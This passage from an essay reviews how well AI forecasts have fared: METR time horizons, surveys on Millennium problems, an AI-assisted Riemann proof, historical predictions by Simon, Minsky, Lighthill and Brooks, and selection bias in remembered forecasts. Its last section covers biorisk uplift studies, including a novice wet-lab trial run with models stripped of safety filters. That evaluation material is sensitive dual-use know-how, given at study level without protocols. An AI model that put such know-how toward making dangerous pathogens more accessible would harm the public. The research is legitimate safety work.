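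A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look smaller. The set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four leading models at the time of the question had each solved one, and together they had solved three, two fewer than GPT-5.2. The forecast was still much too low, but on a test this small, modest progress can raise the score by many percentage points.

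An AI model nearly reached the expert panel's end-of-year forecast for the METR time horizon before the survey had closed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

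The measured time horizon had already passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months to go. Yet 3.4 hours was a reasonable extension of METR's estimate that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about 3.4 by the end of December. From 2024 the doubling time had been closer to four months, which would give more than six hours. Forecasters who follow the trend therefore still have to choose how much of the past to count.

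In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For this question, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI does arrive, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

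Superforecasters were far more doubtful than domain experts in 2022, but on these questions they now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20.

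In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. *Wave 2* (2025) records replies from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Both groups gave a median of about 20% for 2030, and the experts' median for 2040 was 60%.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2027 figure was low mainly because the question counted a Millennium Prize Problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognized the solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027.

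OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, so Mayland's 2% will almost certainly earn an excellent score, even though AI produced the solution more than a year before his forecast's deadline. Anyone who quotes the 2% without the resolution rule will make him sound like a sceptic.

Mayland relied most on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for his higher 2030 forecast. In early 2025, Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and thought other panellists had given it too little weight. A different company solved a Millennium problem at roughly the time Hassabis had suggested.

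### The Riemann hypothesis

None of these groups predicted the largest result of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. Suppose each whole number *x* independently had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the number expected under this model by not much more than the square root of *n*.

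Mowshowitz notes that in July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for when someone would settle the hypothesis was still in the 2040s. By mid-November the forecast had moved to about 2035. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November.

Those dates are a little unfair to the forecasters. Many people on Metaculus leave an old forecast standing for months, so the published figure lags behind what they would say if asked again. Mowshowitz assumes the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Also, if the chance of a proof were the same every year, a median in the mid-2040s would still leave about a 1% chance of one between mid-July and 20 November.

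More recent forecasts point the same way. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Terence Tao suggested, about a month before the announcement, that a proof might come in 2050. Kai Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters on the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. That was a respectable forecast, but Claude did much worse. Asked about a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later said its main mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

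A strong hint had come in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once. One was a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Aaronson thought already had most of the consequences for number theory. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away. He cited the weaker result and said nobody should be sure of such things any more.

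Alpöge's timeline helps to explain why forecasters could not keep up. It begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends with a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, so a forecaster who had last looked at the question in September would have missed all of it. The proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem, in a setting with a key tool that whole numbers seem to lack. Alpöge found a simplified case in which two ideas could be combined, and guided Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

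Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. That may describe what Alpöge and Claude found, but the proof is too long and rough for anyone to be sure yet. If it does, Tao was right about the obstacle but wrong about how long it would take to overcome, much as Bar-Hillel was with translation.

Forecasting when a problem will be solved includes judging how hard it is, so the forecasts were still mistaken if the hypothesis was easier than everyone thought, as some people have suggested. But its difficulty affects what we can learn about AI from those mistakes. The Metaculus question would also have counted a human proof, and Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on one without AI. His draft is more than 900 pages long and, by his own account, far from ready. If his proof holds up, people had underestimated mathematicians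 as well as AI.

The surprise pushed some forecasts far in the other direction. Within about a week, traders on a prediction market raised the probability from 5% to more than 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

Some critics deny that the forecasts failed, because in their view an argument nobody can read is not a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, who give the most careful version of this objection, argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof lets people see for themselves why a statement is true. In principle, anyone with the training can go through the steps without trusting another person. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code, so readers must trust a program.

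The trust is well founded, though. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several different programs, and Williams points out that it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Aaronson accepts that Lean has had serious faults, some of which once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But he notes that mathematicians have had to withdraw several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, and so far none that had one. According to the standard explanation, which De Toffoli and Duede also report, ordinary proofs establish their conclusions because someone could in principle turn them into formal ones. On that account, a formal proof can hardly be worse evidence for the hypothesis than an ordinary one.

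The two sides agree that the argument lacks an explanation people can follow. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they have reconstructed the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Alpöge was more hopeful in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and predicted that the argument would very soon become much simpler.

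## Dismissals that held and promises that failed

Most forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis decades later than it came. The first well-known forecast about AI and mathematics was too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Simon presented the prediction in a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

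Collections of failed dismissals leave out promises like this one. They also leave out the doubts that turned out to be right, so they can't show how often doubters are wrong.

### Simon and Minsky

The talk contained four ten-year predictions, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
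| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996; AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Not by 1967; no agreed test exists for later programs |
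| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Did not happen |

Simon's predictions all missed their dates, and the one about chess came true 30 years late. But anyone who concluded in 1967 that computers would never do what he predicted would also have been wrong about chess and theorems.

At least one person in the field doubted the chess forecast from the start. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". This is weak evidence, because the person quoted was recalling this after the forecast had failed, and dates the talk to 1956, a year too early.

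Simon also famously wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this forecast to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs.

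That defence is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage concerns relative costs, so even if machines were better than people at everything, it could still make economic sense to give people the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon's claim about what machines would be *capable* of was therefore as bold as it sounds, and it failed. His economic forecast was much better. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face service, and robots still struggle with both.

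The most extreme promise of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach, whose article misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, was nearly ready to explore the moon.

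It is safer to judge Minsky by his own publications. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast had failed by 1997. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". No machine had done so when he died in 2016, but this was a milder error because he had hedged.

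Most of Minsky's colleagues were less optimistic. In a rarely quoted 1972 survey, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when they expected human-level AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. It did not exist by 2022, so the largest group has been right so far.

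The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They had designed computers and founded information theory, and their proposal was careful and detailed. Armstrong and colleagues consider why such capable people were so wrong. Computers already did calculations that only highly trained people could do, so there seemed no reason why understanding English, which any child can do, should be much harder. People had not yet noticed that tasks humans find easy are often the hardest for machines.

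### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then said it might take ten, which people who quote him often leave out.

Hinton's five-year forecast failed. His ten-year forecast ends at the end of 2026 and is harder to judge, because "do better than radiologists" could refer to reading images or to the whole job. AI reads some kinds of image very well. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that reported its first results in 2023, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and needed 44% fewer readings. But radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take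 responsibility for the diagnosis. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice to stop training people was clearly wrong, since anyone who followed it would have added to a shortage.

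Car companies made more promises of this kind. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews 20 forecasts about driverless cars, mostly by senior executives, that he had recorded in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. It had none at the end of that year, as Brooks (2021) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*.

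Some doubts about driverless cars also proved wrong, but so gradually that it is hard to say when. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that truck driving would be very difficult to automate. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. A desert race for driverless vehicles that spring seemed to support them, as the best entry got less than eight miles along a course of about 140.

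Five vehicles finished a similar race the following year, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven themselves on public roads. Levy and Murnane's example then became a standard illustration of how quickly pessimism about computers can become outdated. However, Google's cars had a person at the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service with nobody in the driver's seat to the public only in October 2020, in a suburb of Phoenix. By that standard, the doubt held for 16 years. It was also partly about method. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the full set of rules, and nobody has done so, because today's cars learn much of their behaviour from data.

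Sceptics declared victory too early as well. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described doubters as "ultimately validated" after authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. They were right about Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped operating in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. But Waymo kept operating and was serving five American cities by the end of 2025.

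### Shannon and Lighthill

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, was much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect "spectacular results within the next decade or two" from simulated networks of nerve cells, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He was right. Neural networks achieved little before 1983 that an outsider would have noticed. Yet he called this research important and thought it had a long-range future. In 1961 he had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job. Modern neural networks fit that description well, although they run on ordinary computers.

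Muehlhauser found these remarks while looking for experts who had resisted the early optimism. He also describes a 1961 panel at which John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that machines would soon do much more. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could read print faster than a person if it had the right program. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He later chaired ALPAC, the committee whose 1966 report led to the cuts in American funding for machine translation.

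The best-known official doubter was James Lighthill, a British mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to review AI, and it published his report in 1973. He divided the field into three parts:

- Advanced automation, which meant practical tasks such as reading printed characters or guiding machinery.
- Computer models of the brain and nervous system.
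- The building of robots, which was supposed to link the other two.

Lighthill saw value in automation and in brain research, though he thought both had disappointed. He was harshest about robots and general problem-solving. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the same growth in possible sequences that made searching so hard in Go, which can make a method that works on a toy problem fail completely on a real one. He also quoted, with disbelief, letters from respected scientists who thought that machines might reach human-level general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000.

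Most of the report has held up as a description of the AI of its day. According to the histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, AI researchers themselves were finding by the mid-1970s that their methods worked only on simplified problems. The dates in the letters also passed without any such machine. Lighthill's wider view, that a general science of machine intelligence would yield little, looks much worse now that a single kind of neural network can translate, write programs and prove theorems.

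The British government used his report as grounds for ending support for AI research at all but two universities, and funding recovered only in the 1980s. When a doubt causes people to stop trying, slow progress afterwards is weaker evidence that the doubt was right. In this case the effect was probably limited, because American laboratories kept working and did not reach human-level AI either.

### Brooks's scorecard

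Rodney Brooks has kept the most useful record of a doubter's predictions. He ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published several dozen dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

He uses three kinds of date. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Once the answer is clear, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He leaves the original wording unchanged, but the tables contain at least one slip. For the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major American city, the 2021 edition gives NET 2022 and the 2026 edition gives NET 2021.

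In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but that "overall I was a little too optimistic". For example, he had expected that, in 2025 at the earliest, a lab would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to a spot inside someone's front door, but he still knew of no such demonstration.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in summer 2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions, some up to 18 months early. He counted six as right and conceded that the seventh, about regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, had been too optimistic. That left 19 open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". One of the six was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo planned to double from five cities to ten in 2026, so it would have to quintuple in 2027 to prove him wrong.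 That is very unlikely, but strictly the prediction will not have held until 2028 begins.

Brooks has admitted to very few errors of pessimism. In 2021 he acknowledged only one, which he called "hot headed". The most important disputed case is his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2032 that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. By January 2025 he agreed that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he does not count it, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

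Brooks set this condition in January 2019, before any such service existed, when he wrote that "driverless" meant nobody in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's cars drive themselves, and its remote staff mostly give them instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light. In 2026 Brooks relaxed the condition for his prediction about 50 cities, where it made no difference to the result. If he relaxed it here too, his prediction would have been about seven years too pessimistic. Both readings are fair, so the verdict is "held" if remote advice counts as driving and "refuted" if it does not.

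He may also have been too hard on himself about his prediction that conversational agents with long-term memory would be on sale in 2025. He marks it as too optimistic because language models don't update during a conversation. However, ChatGPT could already draw on a user's past conversations that year, which is arguably what he predicted.

Brooks's high score is limited evidence because he grades himself, and because "no earlier than" predictions, which succeed even if the event never happens, are easier to get right than they look. But his forecasts about driverless cars were far more accurate than those the executives made at about the same time. He attributes this to separating the speed of research from the usually much slower speed at which companies can put a technology into use.

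His judgement of language models was worse. In 2018 he correctly predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published work on it. But in January 2021 he classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities", and three years later he named its successors as that next big thing. At the start of 2024 he also warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times reported, but it has not come. Neither the GPT-3 remark nor the warning was a dated prediction, so neither affects his score. His good record is mainly on machines that have to move around in the physical world.

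### Collected forecasts of human-level AI

Brooks fixed his list before he knew any of the answers, whereas most collections start with whatever forecasts people can find. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI in a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from published predictions. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. He and colleagues used the database again in 2014.

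The dates varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years were common, but they also clustered. Of 62 forecasts labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Such a date is near enough to seem relevant, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

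The study's well-known finding of no visible difference between experts and non-experts came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying who was an expert. The study had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecast was made. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave a model or an argument were grouped with the non-experts. Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the Life reporter, seems to have been counted as an expert.

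Both authors accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The mistake also undermines the 2014 review by Armstrong and colleagues, which repeated the finding, so the review's nearly identical spreads of dates for experts and non-experts are not evidence that expertise makes no difference.

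Armstrong then divided the forecasts by the forecaster's actual background, and the groups looked quite different.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but they suggest that the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that kind of work. The clustering at 10 to 25 years remains in every group except the last.

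The database is also a poor sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in one version came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists, and 23 from one blogger's interviews. The original database apparently counted Michie's survey of 67 people as a single prediction, so one person with a striking opinion counted as much as all 67.

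### How memory distorts the record

Suppose experts make 100 dated dismissals, of which 20 fail and 80 hold. Failed dismissals make good stories, so suppose people remember half of them but only one in twenty of those that held. They will remember 10 that failed and 4 that held, a failure rate of about 71%, although the true rate was 20%.

In general, if a share *f* of all dismissals fail, and people are *k* times as likely to remember a failure, the share of failures among remembered cases is

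*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

To calculate the true failure rate from a collection of remembered dismissals, we need to know *k*, how many times as likely failed dismissals are to be remembered as ones that held. If 90% of the dismissals in a collection failed, the true failure rate was 75% when *k* is 3 and about 23% when *k* is 30. Nobody has measured *k* for dismissals of AI, so a list of famous failures is compatible with almost any failure rate.

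The same effect can make optimists look consistently wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed forecasts, 42 of them too optimistic. The list is rough. It counts Hubert Dreyfus as one of its two pessimists for a chess prediction, when he was describing the programs of 1965. But its entry rule matters more than such errors, because it admits only forecasts whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. This excludes everyone who said "never", since they set no deadline. It also excludes Piet Hut's estimate that Go would take a hundred years, until 2097, and Daniel Litt's bet on number theory papers, which runs to 2030, though machines beat Hut's date and Litt has conceded.

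An unbiased collection of forecasts would have to be chosen without regard to the results, for example by taking every forecast about AI in certain journals and newspapers between two dates. The collectors would copy the exact wording, deadline and any stated probability, and include promises as well as dismissals. They would define success before looking up the outcomes, and people with no stake in the answer would do the scoring. Forecasts that nobody can yet settle would stay in the total, and ten statements by one person would not count as ten independent opinions.

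No collection of published dismissals meets all these conditions. Grace's surveys come closest for forecasts in general, because their questions were fixed in advance. By mid-2023, about as many milestones from the 2016 round had arrived early as late, which is a very different picture from the one either kind of list gives.

### Promises and dismissals side by side

The table sorts some of the clearest cases by what the forecaster claimed and whether the claim was right. Some people appear twice because they made more than one claim.

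| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **"AI will"** | The Spracklens on a chess champion in about 15 years; Hsu on Go by 2017; Bowling on Go by 2020; Alexander on pictures by 2025 | Simon on four achievements by 1967; McCarthy on beating David Levy by 1978; Minsky on AI within a generation; Hinton on radiology in five years; Musk on a million robotaxis |
| **"AI will not"** | Bar-Hillel on good automatic translation in the foreseeable future; Shannon on neural networks before 1983; David Levy on chess for ten years; Brooks on most of his dates so far | Bar-Hillel on translation ever approaching human quality; Hofstadter on specialised chess champions; Hut on Go; Bender and Koller on three plus five; LeCun on objects on tables; Tao on FrontierMath |

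The number of names in each box doesn't measure how often such forecasts succeed, because the boxes include only cases that somebody found worth recording. Undated claims also skew the two rows in opposite directions, since a prediction that AI will not do something can never be scored as right if it has no date.

The table doesn't distinguish near misses from wild ones. Kasparov's last forecast about chess was far closer than Hut's about Go, but both would go in the same box. The table also has no category for people who were right about a method but wrong about the capability, so it leaves out much of what was most valuable in Dreyfus's work. And it makes related errors look independent. Bender and Koller underestimated what a network can learn from text alone, and so did LeCun, so their two entries are closer to one mistake than two.

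## Forecasts about harm that have been checked

Very few forecasts about harm from AI have outcomes yet. Most of those that do are about biology, where the fear is that AI will help people without expert training make a dangerous virus. Forecasters have made large mistakes there in both directions.

### A virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong results in geopolitical tournaments, on how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

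Participants then estimated the risk again, assuming AI had reached particular capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. On that assumption, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% a year. If the yearly risks stayed constant, the total risk over ten years would be about 3% without that assumption and 14% with it.

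The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most survey participants thought no model would match the top team on a virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. METR (2026) notes that o3 also beat 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties. The experts surveyed knew the subject far better than the generalists did, but both groups predicted too late a date.

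However, only the forecast of the date can be checked so far. The risk estimates will be very hard to check, because a yearly risk of 1.5% means one such epidemic every 67 years on average, and 0.3% means one every 333 years. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be consistent with both estimates.

When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than their median for the test score. This is odd, because making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about viruses is. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but these two suggest that many experts treated the test as a measure of practical ability.

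They were more hopeful about safeguards. Their forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass the safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with novices

That summer, researchers at the non-profit Active Site measured practical ability directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks for low-risk tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report giving 77 randomly chosen participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.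 Participants worked without human guidance, and the scientists who judged their results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures. The table gives the medians reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

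| Group | Success with internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' median forecasts came closest, virologists' were furthest off, and biosecurity experts' fell in between. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, this order held in just over three-quarters of the samples. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

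The virologists' main error was to expect far too much of novices, with or without AI, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. They may have predicted how much models would help no worse than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, and put the multiple for the core tasks at 1.32. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35, and a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters thought.

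That range also limits how well the trial can test the forecasts as a whole. The prediction that 27% of the model group would succeed was plainly wrong. But the overall median forecasts, 12% without models and 27% with them, imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still just inside the range. There were so few successes that two more in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

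There were signs of a modest benefit. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded in the model group, and on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the model group did significantly better on one of the core tasks (80% to 63%). This was one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

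The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. This made finishing the three core tasks easier than carrying out a whole project alone. But somebody with a real project could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using the models. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped to run the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. The trial also covered only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who needs less help but can make better use of it.

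### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

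The result surprised most of the forecasters but changed their view of the danger only slightly. That is defensible, since harm depends not only on a novice's success in a laboratory but also on motive, materials and the response of health authorities. Their view also moved little in the other direction. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they raised their median risk estimate only to 0.7%.

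The starting figure of 0.3% is puzzling. In the earlier virology study, experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the test. By the time of this survey, o3 had done that, but the median estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and some people in the second may not have heard about o3's score. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about statements like "I would be much more worried if AI could do X", because people may be no more worried once AI can do X.

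The forecasters expect slow progress, with a median forecast of a 7% success rate if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Given how far earlier forecasters missed on the written test, the 2030 figure could easily be too low.

### Why a high test score didn't help novices much

A high score on the virology test means that a model gave good answers to questions written by experts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, recognise a bad answer, and then do the work by hand. The test measures only one part of this, so forecasters could both underestimate the models' scores and overestimate their practical value. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the test to a driver's manual, since memorising the manual doesn't make someone a good driver.

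The participants' behaviour supports this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so access alone was probably not what held people back.

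Many commentators concluded that the barrier was tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing something. If so, better models might not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a different problem. One core task involved a choice that required no manual skill, and the models often gave participants wrong advice about it. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but by the new count only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

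Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is still a good measurement of what models did for novices in mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about current AI because part of the barrier it found came from model weaknesses that have since diminished. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too much on other people's inexperience for protection.

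The amount that models help people with written tasks can change quickly. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Both used models that are now several generations old. By February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had reported that novices with language models beat both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done on a computer. According to the review, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the novices without them.

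Britain's AI Security Institute has reported stronger practical effects than Active Site did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that the institute's internal studies found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. The first finding concerns a written plan and fits the other evidence on written work. The second is harder to compare with the trial, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, with and without AI, and the quoted finding doesn't show how many more succeed with a model than without one.

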